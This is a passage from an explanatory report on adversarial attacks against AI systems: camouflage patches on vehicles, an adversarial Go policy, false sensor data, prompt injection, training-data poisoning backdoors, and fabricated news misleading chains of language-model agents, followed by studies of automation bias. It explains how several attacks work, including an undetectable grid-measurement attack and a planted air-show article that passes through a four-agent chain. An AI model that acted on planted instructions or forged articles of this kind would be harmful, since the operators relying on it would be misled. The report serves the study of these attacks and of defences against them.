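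Outdoors, the roof patch worked better than the strips. Woo and Lee filmed three cars from a building at about 40 metres and from a drone at about 60 metres, collecting 7,351 frames. From the building, the detector kept 20 to 34 per cent of its normal confidence with the roof patch and 43 to 75 per cent with the strips. From the drone, it kept 21 per cent with a roof patch in the shade but 75 per cent in one of the sunny tests. These are average confidence scores, so they do not measure how many cars the detector missed.

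Part of the effect comes from simply covering the car. In the digital test, the detector scored 56 out of 100 on a standard measure of accuracy with clean images and 6 with the optimised roof patch. A randomly patterned patch lowered the score to 20, a drop about 70 per cent as large. Woo and Lee attribute the loss mainly to the optimised pattern, but their confidence scores support that better than their accuracy scores do.

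Shrestha and colleagues limited their pattern to colours that a particular printer could reproduce, and compared every result with that of an ordinary decal of the same size. In simulation, the optimised decal beat the ordinary one by at most 2.6 percentage points against four object detectors. It did better against some segmentation models, which label every pixel of an image instead of drawing a box around each object. Against one segmentation model, 69 per cent of attacks succeeded when the camera was 19 to 30 metres up, but only 4 per cent when it was 50 to 63 metres up.

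Attacks also succeeded less often when one pattern had to cover more situations. When the researchers designed a separate pattern for each of 24 images, every attack succeeded. A single pattern meant for all vehicles, heights and positions succeeded on 58 per cent of the same images, and on 42 per cent once it also had to be printable. An attacker using a pattern made for one image would have to know in advance exactly where the camera would be. Striking pictures of a classifier missing vehicles may therefore come from attacks that nobody could carry out in the field.

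The team then stuck printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from distances scaled to match the simulation. None of the 21 comparable attempts succeeded. An attack with a success rate of about 13 per cent would still fail 21 times in a row one time in twenty, so the result rules out only higher rates. The success rate in the simulation was 12 per cent, so the test was too small to show whether printing had weakened the decal. Shrestha and colleagues warn against applying the figure to full-size vehicles outdoors.

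The two 2026 studies also review earlier physical tests, which had mixed results. Du and colleagues put patches on and near cars and reported that the attack they had developed on a computer also worked in the physical world. Hartnett and colleagues found overhead attacks substantially harder than previous work had suggested. Both 2026 studies used civilian vehicles and publicly available models, so their rates can't be assumed to apply to a military system with its own training data and sensors.

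### Models that read images and text

A model that reads both images and text gives an attacker two inputs to alter. *Search-Based Testing of Modality Sensitivity in Vision Language Models* (2026) tested four such models on finding requested objects in a scene, changing the image, the written request or both. For the Chinese model Qwen, changing both worked best in two of the four types of scene and tied with changing only the request in a third. A test that altered only images would have underestimated that model's weakness.

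The researchers also gave the altered images and requests to paid online workers, who made 2,976 assessments. The workers could draw boxes around the objects or reject the task as unclear. This check helps distinguish alterations that deceive the machine in particular from those that spoil the task by confusing people just as much.

*Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes an attack on the vision encoder, the component that turns an image into numbers for the language model. The researchers calculated each alteration to an image using only the encoder, then used a separate language model to judge whether the resulting descriptions had changed in meaning. An attacker could therefore prepare an image with access to only the encoder. The four models tested were small, with roughly two to seven billion parameters, and the researchers acknowledged that these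 models may perform less well than the largest commercial systems.

### People looking at the same images

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, designed image alterations to fool ten classifiers at once. They first added a stage to each classifier that blurred the image roughly as the human eye does. Then 38 people saw each image for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flashing patterns, and chose between two answers such as "cat" and "dog". For comparison, the participants saw unaltered images and images with the alteration turned upside down, which added just as much noise but no longer lined up with the picture.

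The alterations succeeded 57 to 89 per cent of the time against two classifiers that had not been used to design them. The upside-down versions changed fewer than 1.5 per cent of those classifiers' answers. People also made more mistakes on the altered images, but the effect was far smaller. Veerabadran and colleagues, using what appears to be the same data, estimated the increase over the upside-down version at 4 to 9 percentage points. When neither answer was correct, people chose the one the attacker wanted more often than chance would predict.

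People generally recognised the objects in these images when they had unlimited time. But in a test without a time limit, Veerabadran and colleagues found that people confused cats and dogs in 13.5 per cent of altered images and 8.9 per cent of the controls, though the alteration may have hidden parts of the animals. In each of three experiments, they also showed about 390 people two nearly identical versions of a picture and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat. People chose the version that a machine would favour about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. An officer who has a minute to look at a camera picture should therefore catch most such alterations, but one who gets only a glimpse may be misled slightly in the same way as the machine.

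A reviewer could do better still by predicting the machine's errors. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed 200 people abstract patterns that a classifier had labelled as familiar objects, such as a bagel or a pinwheel. When asked which of two labels the machine had chosen, participants were right 74 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. In a harder version with 48 labels, 88 per cent of participants did better than chance.

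Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that agreement was weak despite the 88 per cent figure. People choosing from 48 labels matched the machine on about 10 per cent of images, compared with the 2 per cent expected from guessing. Dujmović and colleagues then ran their own test with four labels, in which the wrong labels named objects that shared colours or shapes with the image. Agreement was 28.5 per cent, barely above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. People in the earlier experiments had apparently ruled out labels by superficial features. They also knew that a machine had labelled each strange image, whereas an officer does not know which recommendations to suspect.

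Adversarial training does not bring a classifier's judgement into line with people's. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images on which two adversarially trained classifiers gave opposite answers, then asked 60 people to choose between those answers. Each of the four classifiers agreed with people about half the time. The average had to be 50 per cent, because every human answer matched exactly one of the two classifiers, but one classifier could still have done noticeably better than the others, and none did. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 classifiers that were not used to make the images. These agreed with a person 67 per cent of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81 per cent of the time.

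### Superhuman Go programs

An attacker can also beat a machine without tampering with its input. KataGo, an openly available Go program, is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program solely to defeat it. The attacking program practised against a fixed copy of KataGo and could find out how that copy would respond to any position, but could not read its weights. Training the attacker took less than 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo.

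The attacking program won 97 per cent of 1,000 games against a version of the Go program KataGo that ran 4,096 steps of look-ahead search per move, enough to beat the best human players. With 10 million steps per move, which can take more than an hour on good home hardware, KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games. The attacking program plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by drawing it into forming a ring of stones and then capturing the ring, a danger that KataGo fails to detect.

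KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of a game it went on to lose, and often corrected the estimate only one move before the capture. An operator watching that number would have had almost no warning. Every move was legal and the program was running normally, so the attack fits Libicki's description of a semantic attack quite closely.

One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from game records. Playing without a computer's help, the expert won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server and also beat Leela Zero, another superhuman program. The attacking program won only 6 per cent of its games against Leela Zero because it had trained for KataGo's responses, whereas the expert understood the idea behind the attack and could apply it to a different opponent.

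KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attack to its training. The original attacker then won very few games, but after further practice it won 47 per cent against an updated version at 4,096 steps per move. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others:

- Training on known attack positions did not protect KataGo against new attacks. One new attacker beat the December 2023 version in 91 per cent of games with an unrelated trick, at 512 steps per move. Another won 56 per cent against the May 2024 version with a larger ring, even at 65,536 steps.
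- Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence produced a program that beat the earlier attackers. A fresh attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing, won 81 per cent of games against it at 512 steps.
- Replacing KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, a more recent design, did not remove the weakness. The new program still lost to the original ring attack, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*.

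These defences made attacks harder, and deeper search by the defender generally lowered the attacker's success. But the trained programs kept failing when the ring's size or shape changed, even though a person can easily explain to a novice how to avoid it. Tseng and colleagues had expected Go to favour the defender, since the rules allow few kinds of move and the programs already play far above human level. Go also gives the attacker advantages that war may not, including unlimited private practice against an exact copy of the opponent, which has no second source of information.

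### Sensors that agree on a false value

Engineers often try to catch false inputs by comparing sensors, but this comparison cannot detect an error that is the same in every sensor. Suppose three radars put an aircraft at distances of 40.1, 40.0 and 39.9 kilometres, and the software raises an alarm if any reading is more than half a kilometre from the average. If an attacker adds 5 kilometres to the first reading, the average rises to 41.7 and the false reading is 3.4 kilometres from it, which triggers the alarm. If the attacker adds 5 kilometres to all three, the readings agree as closely as before, so there is no alarm, and the aircraft appears 5 kilometres further away than it is.

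Research on power grids has shown that the false shifts do not have to be equal. Grid operators cannot measure everything they need to know, so software estimates the state of the network from many meters and checks whether the readings fit together. In a simplified case, one meter measures A, a second measures B and a third measures A + B. True readings might be 10, 4 and 14. An attacker who changes them by +2, −1 and +1 produces 12, 3 and 15, which also fit together.

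Yao Liu, Peng Ning and Michael Reiter described the general form of this attack in 2009. In the usual linear approximation, the readings are z = Hx + e, where x is the true state, H describes how each meter depends on that state, and e is measurement error. The software finds the estimate x̂ that best fits the readings, then raises an alarm if the remaining mismatch, z − Hx̂, is too large. The attacker picks any false change c to the state and adds Hc to the readings. The best estimate becomes x̂ + c, and the new mismatch is z + Hc − H(x̂ + c), which equals z − Hx̂, so the attack makes an alarm no more likely, whatever the threshold.

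The attacker needs to know H and to control the right meters. In the small example, securing any two of the three meters would determine both A and B, so a false third reading would be detectable. A few well-protected sensors can therefore give more protection than many exposed ones. Mixing types of sensor gives less protection if they share a weak point, such as a time signal that an attacker can falsify.

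### Defences and the step to the field

Adversarial training remains a standard defence for image classifiers, but its benefits are limited. The best of the four classifiers that Reznik and colleagues used to generate their images labels 80 per cent of ordinary test images correctly, and 62 per cent when an attacker may change every pixel by up to 4 units in 255. The second figure applies only to changes within that limit, which a patch exceeds by changing a small area completely.

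Failed attacks are weak evidence that a defence works. In one simulation by Shrestha and colleagues, a decal succeeded against a segmentation model only 0.5 per cent of the time, which made the model look almost immune. They then discovered that their method of designing the decal had malfunctioned. After they fixed it, the success rate rose to 5.9 per cent.

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has run two programmes on the problem. Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) developed defences and public software for testing them. Its successor in this area, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), concentrates on attacking complete military systems to find their weaknesses. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) acknowledged that researchers had mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories,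 where they had complete control over the data. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How vulnerable is battlefield artificial intelligence (AI) to cyber and electronic warfare* (2025) reported that there was no way to assess the AI systems that US forces had already deployed.

In the field, later steps in the decision chain can also stop a false label. Suppose, as in the earlier decoy example, that half of false labels pass data fusion and the officer accepts 60 per cent of those. The 69 per cent rate that Shrestha and colleagues found at low altitude would then lead to a wrong decision 21 per cent of the time, and their 4 per cent rate at higher altitude about 1 per cent of the time. A real attacker may also know less about the model than the researchers did, but physical tricks such as decoys and false satellite signals don't depend on the details of one neural network.

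SABER should measure some of these differences. It covers autonomous aircraft and ground vehicles that US forces could field within one to three years, according to ExecutiveGov's *DARPA Announces Securing AI for Battlefield Effective Robustness Program*. The attacking team will receive different amounts of information about each system, so that DARPA can see how much an attack depends on inside knowledge. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) also tells the team to consider several sensors at once, including colour cameras and laser ranging on the ground vehicle, and colour and thermal cameras on the drone. In February 2026, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* reported that BAE Systems had won a $3.9 million contract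 to develop tools and techniques for these assessments.

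## Laboratory attacks on language models and chains of AI agents

An attacker has to alter pixels or print a patch to fool an image classifier, but can attack a language model with ordinary sentences. These can contain planted instructions (prompt injection) or false statements that lead the model to a wrong conclusion. Developers have made progress against prompt injection, but false statements are harder to stop because operators want the model to act on incoming information.

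### One channel for instructions and information

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. In later calculations, each token can influence how the model processes the tokens after it. The word "delete" starts with the same numbers whether it comes from the operator or from a web page the operator wants summarised. Developers put markers around outside text and train the model to treat everything between them as material to read. But the markers are also tokens, and how reliably they work depends on that training.

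*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that models that give all text the same kind of representation cannot prevent prompt injection perfectly. Such a model cannot reliably recover where a passage came from. Outside text also enters the calculation that determines what the model does next, and a finite set of training examples cannot cover every way of wording an instruction. The proof does not establish how rare failures can become.

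One remedy, tested in *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025), is to rotate the numbers that represent each token in a document. In a simplified version with two numbers per token, a word might be (3, 1) in an instruction and (−1, 3) in a document. Models trained this way were better at separating instructions from data and at resisting prompt injection, with no loss of performance. Even perfect separation, though, would not stop false statements in a document correctly marked as data.

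### A false notice in a chain of four agents

Suppose the coastal battery uses four AI agents. A reader collects overnight news and notices, a summariser condenses them, a planner proposes changes to the watch, and an actor carries out the changes. An attacker plans to send in drones at eleven, and publishes an article on a new website falsely announcing an air show that will bring light aircraft along the coast between ten and noon.

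The reader accurately notes that a site that first appeared last week reports an air show and that the filed flight plans do not include one. The summariser has to fit 200 such notes on a page, so it writes only that an air show will take place from ten to noon. The planner receives that sentence alongside summaries of official notices and proposes lowering the priority of slow aircraft near the coast during those hours. The actor receives the proposal from a trusted part of the chain and changes the setting.

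The summariser drops the claim's doubtful origin. The planner then turns the claim into a recommendation, so the actor receives no outside text to check. A filter for prompt injection would have found nothing, because the article contained no instructions.

A caveat is more likely to be lost in a longer chain. If each of three handovers preserves it 80 per cent of the time, it reaches the actor in 51 per cent of cases (0.8³).

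A caveat can also reach the last step of a chain without affecting the output. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, planted fabricated news in several forecasting systems. One was a reconstruction of the AIA Forecaster, in which ten agents search the news and make forecasts, and a supervisor agent reviews them. In 29 per cent of attacked runs, the supervisor noted that the event rested on a single report or was missing from other coverage. But it could replace the agents' average only when it had high confidence in its own forecast, which happened in 10 of 300 runs. The system's output was a single number and had no field for recording that the evidence was weak.

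### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also plant material in the model's training text, long before the chain runs. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, measured how much material an attacker would need. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document began with normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. If the attack worked, the trained model wrote normally until it met the trigger and then produced gibberish. Such a hidden response is called a backdoor.

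The attack worked on models of every size with 250 documents, but 100 were not enough. For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of that text. Under that assumption, an attack that took 250 documents on the smallest model would have taken about 5,400 on the largest, which was trained on about 22 times as much text.

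The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data when the team poisoned a later stage of training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. In a separate test, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German weakened as the model trained on more clean text.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach and that the largest model tested was much smaller than leading ones. The result therefore does not show that 250 documents could teach a leading model a complex behaviour, such as secretly sending out data. Gibberish on the officer's screen would also alert the crew, so this backdoor is closer to disruption than to a semantic attack.

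*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested a less conspicuous attack, in which comments planted in public discussion pages were meant to make models favour one named entity over another. When the comments made up 0.1 per cent of the training text, a model with 65 million parameters chose the favoured entity 74 per cent of the time, up from 55 per cent. Further training to turn the model into an assistant removed about 60 per cent of the effect, and more than 85 per cent in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters. This trend favours the defender, but even the largest of these models is very small by current standards.

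According to *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), later studies also found that poisoned pages can get through realistic systems for collecting web text and need not contain the trigger explicitly. Those studies measured what a chatbot writes. For an attack on a chain of agents to work, the planted behaviour would also have to survive the training that turns a model into an agent, and then cause an action.

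Testing a model's factual knowledge may not reveal the damage done by false training documents. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, compared models trained on false documents with models trained on matching true ones. A model could answer a factual question correctly and still make the wrong choice in a game that depended on the same fact. In another test, the false material was Facebook posts that exaggerated the number of arson arrests during the 2019–20 Australian bushfires. Some models did not repeat the inflated number but still said that people had been arrested for arson. An operator checking whether poisoned text has affected a planner therefore has to test its plans as well as its answers.

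### Fabricated articles in retrieved documents

Many systems search for recent documents before they answer, a step called retrieval. An attacker can therefore publish an article where the search will find it, without needing to influence training. Zhang and Stadie tested this with 183 questions about share prices and 308 from prediction markets, where people bet on events. Their attacker knew the question but nothing about the system, and wrote one plausible news report per question.

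The researchers first placed the report directly in the model's input, above four genuine passages. Among forecasts that had pointed the other way, 82 per cent of those on stocks and 74 per cent of those on prediction-market questions switched to the side the report supported. Random variation explains some of the switching, since 17 per cent of opposing stock forecasts also switched when the researchers reran the system without the report. A genuine new article in the same position changed 22 per cent of decisions, compared with 64 per cent for the fabricated report.

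The researchers then put the report in a news archive and let each system search for itself. On the stock questions, a system that searched once found the report in 17 per cent of runs. Reconstructions of two leading multi-agent systems found it in about 90 per cent, because their agents ran many differently worded searches. On political questions, the single-search system switched 31 per cent of opposing forecasts, and the multi-agent systems switched 63 and 74 per cent. The gap was much smaller for stocks, where the single-search system switched 33 per cent and the multi-agent systems 33 and 41 per cent. Thorough searching helps these systems forecast well, but it also makes them more likely to find the attacker's report.

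Asking the model to spot fabrications doesn't solve the problem. Four models flagged 98 per cent of the fabricated reports but also 46 per cent of the genuine passages. At those rates, if one article in 1,000 were fabricated, only about one in 470 flagged articles would be fabricated. The models had no way to check events after their training, so they could not reliably tell true news from invented news.

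A user who watched only the overall accuracy could easily miss the attack, because it barely changed. The system predicted the direction of share prices correctly 48 per cent of the time without the report and 52 per cent with it. But its forecasts now mostly followed the attacker's guesses. When the attacker had picked the wrong direction, accuracy fell from 50 to 15 per cent, and when the attacker had picked the right one, it rose from 46 to 86 per cent. The attacker was right about half the time, so the two effects nearly cancelled out.

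Contradictory evidence did not make the models cautious. When Zhang and Stadie supplied two fabricated articles that argued opposite directions, 83 per cent of the models' written explanations mentioned the conflict, but none of the 614 explanations hedged about the direction. The share of forecasts on these questions that were too small to act on fell from 68 per cent without any fabricated articles to 31 per cent with both. An attacker who tries to paralyse a forecasting system with contradictory articles may therefore get confident forecasts in an unpredictable direction.

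*The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) tested smaller, openly available models on 500 questions with known outcomes. One fabricated article moved 56 per cent of eligible forecasts across the 50 per cent line, and ten moved 89 per cent. These figures overstate the effect of deception, since five balanced articles on the same topic moved 30 per cent of forecasts from "no" to "yes".

A stricter relevance filter made the system more vulnerable. The normal filter kept up to ten articles, 4.1 of them fabricated on average, while the stricter one kept up to five, 3.7 of them fabricated on average. The attacker's articles passed the filter because they directly addressed the question. At the battery, a summariser that keeps only the most relevant notes would also be more likely to keep an article written for the planner.

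### Prompt injection against agents

Models have become more resistant to planted instructions in tests. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. About 3 per cent of the attempts succeeded, with rates from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more resistant.

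An attack's success rate depends on the setting and the number of attempts. VentureBeat reported that all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time without extra safeguards. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded in 78.6 per cent of cases without extra safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them. If every attempt had an independent 17.8 per cent chance of success, 200 attempts would almost always be enough, so some test cases must have been much more resistant than others.

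Claude Opus 5 did considerably better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, though a true attack success rate of 2.3 per cent would still produce that result one time in twenty. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes that model as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded more often through tools and outside content than through direct chat. Agents in a chain receive most of their text through tools and outside content.

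An agent that resists planted instructions may still be misled by false information. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) gave a trading agent either false market information or planted instructions, then checked whether it changed its decision on 15 US stocks. False information changed the decision 62 per cent of the time and planted instructions 14 per cent, or 16 per cent excluding instructions about tools the agent did not have. With no attack, the decision never changed in 150 repeated runs.

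The agent used GPT-4o-mini, an old and inexpensive model, but switching to a better model only partly protected it. On five of the strongest attacks, GPT-4o-mini changed its decision 65 per cent of the time, GPT-4o 44 per cent and GPT-5 45 per cent. The larger GPT-4o rejected false technical indicators that contradicted the market data in its input. It still acted on 93 per cent of invented events, such as a chief executive's arrest, because nothing in its input contradicted them. GPT-5 acted on 43 per cent of the invented events but accepted 60 per cent of the false indicators.

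*The Facade of Truth* (2026) found a similar weakness in judging facts. GPT-5 identified 95 per cent of the hardest false claims as misinformation. The share fell to 39 per cent after one round of fabricated supporting evidence and to 25 per cent after five.

### When more agents help

Adding agents can weaken an attack or have no effect, depending on how they are connected. Wang and Saxena compared a single trading agent with three arrangements on eight stocks, using the same market data and false information:

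| Arrangement | Attacks that changed the decision |
|---|---|
| One agent | 75% |
| News analyst, then risk evaluator, then trader | 28% |
| Three specialist analysts, then an aggregator, then trader | 9% |
| Three analysts who debate for two rounds, then trader | 74% |

The false claim appeared in at least one intermediate agent's output in every multi-agent run. The aggregator compared it with the other analysts' assessments and passed the trader a hedged summary. In the debate arrangement, the analysts repeated the claim to one another until the trader saw three of them agreeing. If the battery's summariser worked like the aggregator, its sentence about the air show would mention the missing flight plan.

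Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, also found that more structure helped. They steadily fed trading systems false, negative social-media posts about Apple. Depending on the share of posts that were false, a single agent's return over the month fell by 5 to 6 percentage points, while the return of a system with three analysts and two coordinators fell by 0.3 to 2.4 points. The experiment covered one stock in November 2021, so the direction of the result is more informative than its size.

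The benefit also depends on the model. In Zhang and Stadie's experiments with three fast, inexpensive models, the AIA Forecaster's ten agents and supervisor lowered the share of switched forecasts from 80 to 54 per cent. With Grok 4.20, the share was 97 per cent for a single call and 96 per cent for the whole system. Ten agents add very little protection when they all follow the same article, which is another case of correlated failure.

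An attacker may also control one of the agents. *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (2026) found that majority voting protects a trading system only while the compromised agents are too few to decide the vote. A compromised agent that makes the final decision overrides the other agents' conclusions. In the four-agent chain, the actor agent therefore needs the strongest protection, even though the false article enters through the reader agent.

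### How a false claim spreads

Instructions can also pass from agent to agent. According to the survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026), Lee and Tiwari showed in 2024 how a malicious instruction could make an agent copy it to others. Gu and colleagues spread a similar attack between agents through images stored in their memories. False claims can spread without such a mechanism, because agents pass on claims as part of their normal work.

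In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) traced this process in groups of five agents. Each agent saw only part of a story in which people moved an object from place to place, and the group had to work out where the object ended up. Two agents had seen its final position. All five agents were honest in one condition, and one of the two witnesses lied in the other. The team ran 120 stories with groups built on each of GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5.

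A majority of the honest agents reached the right answer in 72.5 per cent of runs when nobody lied, and in 14.2 per cent when one witness lied. Part of this drop may be reasonable, because a group cannot always tell which of two conflicting witnesses is lying. The group reached no consensus in about half of the failures, but in the other half most of the honest agents chose the liar's false location. In the final round, the agents who had not seen the ending endorsed the liar's account in 71 per cent of their statements and the honest witness's in 25 per cent.

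The lie still misled the other agents after the witness who told it had left. In a follow-up with GPT-5.5, one witness testified and then left before the discussion. The others found the truth in 93 of 120 runs when that witness had said nothing useful, and in 37 when it had lied. By the last round, honest agents were citing the lie and one another's references to it. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studied a related case with no malicious agent, and Yan and colleagues cite it as evidence that honest agents can keep and repeat a false fact on their own.

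Yan and colleagues also added three observers who had seen none of the events. When the observers joined the discussion, false majorities fell by 90 per cent, but correct majorities fell too. In weapons decisions, a group that ends in doubt is usually safer than one that agrees on the wrong target, but doubt is little help to a crew that has ninety seconds to decide.

### Defences for agent chains

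Tracking where information came from would address the loss at the summariser if the attacker cannot forge the record. Lu and Zhang tried accepting only the 2,000 most frequent publishers in their archive, which stopped articles from unknown sites. When the attacker put an accepted publisher's name on the same articles, 77 per cent of eligible forecasts crossed the threshold. The record therefore has to be based on something like a signed feed or a verified web domain, and each agent has to pass it on in a form that the next agent cannot drop.

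A language model may not make good use of such a record by itself. In Lu and Zhang's tests, the same articles had almost exactly the same effect whether the label named a major news agency or an obscure site. Wang and Saxena cut the success of a false arrest report from 100 per cent to zero by removing words that named a source, such as "federal investigators", from the story itself, though they tested only one stock with five runs per version. The two results would fit together if models respond to official-sounding language in an article, which an attacker can easily imitate, and pay little attention to who published it.

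Filtering and isolation work better together than separately, according to Zhang and Stadie, but they have drawbacks. With a filter that removed suspected fabrications, 23 per cent of stock forecasts switched, down from 74 per cent. The filter also discarded 34 per cent of genuine passages and missed 65 per cent of real articles in which the attacker had changed one fact. Isolation involved dividing the archive into eight parts, forecasting from each one separately and taking the median. One false article can then affect only one of the eight forecasts, but four differently worded versions of it raised the switching rate from 15 to 38 per cent.

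The combined defence stopped both of those workarounds, but sixteen altered copies still raised the switching rate to 18 per cent, about twice the level with no attack. The defence used 48 model calls per question instead of one. Systems that search the open web cannot divide the archive as the defence requires, because they do not control it.

Separating trusted from untrusted text mainly helps against planted instructions. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes designs that label each region of the input and let a program outside the model decide which content may authorise an action. At the battery, such a program could let the reader's articles inform a plan but never change a setting. The planner's proposal is a weak point because it comes from a trusted agent even when it is based only on an untrusted article. The program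 would have to treat anything derived from the article as untrusted too.

Limiting what an agent may do reduces the damage when other defences fail. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, each false report led an agent with $20,000 of buying power to commit about $16,000. A rule against committing more than 5 per cent of buying power on an unconfirmed report would cap that at $1,000, regardless of the model's output. Wang and Saxena recommend such limits but measured only the aggregator arrangement. For the battery, a comparable rule would require a filed flight plan or an officer's approval before the actor lowers any aircraft's priority. The rule would also delay justified changes, and approval helps only if the officer sees the original article and its age.

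### Differences between test chains and real ones

Some features of the experiments favour the attacker. Sua and colleagues assumed that the false posts had already reached the trading system, and Wang and Saxena inserted theirs directly. A real attacker has to get past search rankings, spam filters and paid news feeds. Genuine reporting may also contradict the lie within minutes. Wang and Saxena added up to 240 other headlines without weakening the attack, but these were general market news and none contradicted the false claim.

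Other features of the tests make the attacks look weaker than they might be in practice. Wang and Saxena usually placed the false item under a label that marked it as adversarial. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never changed its decision when the items were labelled this way, but it did so 46 per cent of the time when the same items appeared as ordinary headlines. Most tests also end after a single decision, while a working chain may store a false claim in memory and reuse it for weeks. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) begins to address this by studying agents whose memories change as they exchange messages.

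Most of these experiments concern trading and forecasting, where a wrong answer is easy to score. There is much less evidence of this kind for intelligence work. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of AI tools for analysing public information, found no paper that measured whether the tools improved decisions.

The trading and forecasting studies also did not give the same false reports to people. Wang and Saxena plausibly argue that a human trader who read about an arrest might hesitate or check a second source, and that traders would disagree with one another, but they tested only machines.

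## Experiments on people who act on machine advice

In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a comparison of people doing the same simulated cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) described it as the first such direct comparison. The researchers looked for two kinds of mistake. A person makes an error of commission by following wrong advice, as the officer at the missile battery would by accepting a recommendation to fire on an airliner. A person makes an error of omission by missing something the machine failed to flag, such as a cruise missile that the software has mistaken for an airliner and left off the officer's list.

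### Missed events and wrong prompts

Skitka's NASA report *Automation* describes the experiment in detail. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever they passed a waypoint on a map, and watched gauges for readings in the red zone. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. Skitka told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right. Of the 100 events, the aid gave no prompt for six and a wrong prompt for another six.

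| Average result per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Missed events, of the six with no prompt | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong prompts followed, of six | 3.9 | None given |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events that it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3 per cent of the same events. The aid also gave six wrong prompts. Students followed 65 per cent of these, although the correct reading was on the same screen, and only one student followed none.

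The aid was still worth having, because it helped more on the ordinary events than it hurt on the other twelve. If the students had kept behaving the same way, it would have done more harm than good once it failed on about one event in five. An attacker doesn't need to make a real system fail that often, since one missed missile can outweigh any number of correct responses to routine tracks.

Being wary of the aid in general did not stop the students from following its wrong prompts. On average they thought its prompts were right about 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94 per cent. Their wariness probably failed to protect them because knowing that a machine makes mistakes does not help a busy person to recognise one.

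Professional pilots made the same kind of error in a more realistic simulator. During a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, the alert display showed a false engine-fire warning. Before the flight, the researchers had reminded the pilots of five other signs of an engine fire. Virtually all of them shut down an engine, according to Aviation Today, yet they wrote afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and Heers also found that pilots tended to "remember" expected cues that had never appeared. A crew may therefore sincerely but wrongly tell an investigator that they cross-checked a false alarm.

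### Identifying aircraft with human or AI advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied the same question with a military task and a much larger group. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person did ten rounds with either 10 or 7 seconds to answer and some of the aircraft's features hidden. In most rounds, the person then received advice and could change the answer. The advice came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", with a note that the adviser had completed extensive testing and training or was still undergoing it. Horowitz and Kahn chose at random whether the advice was right.

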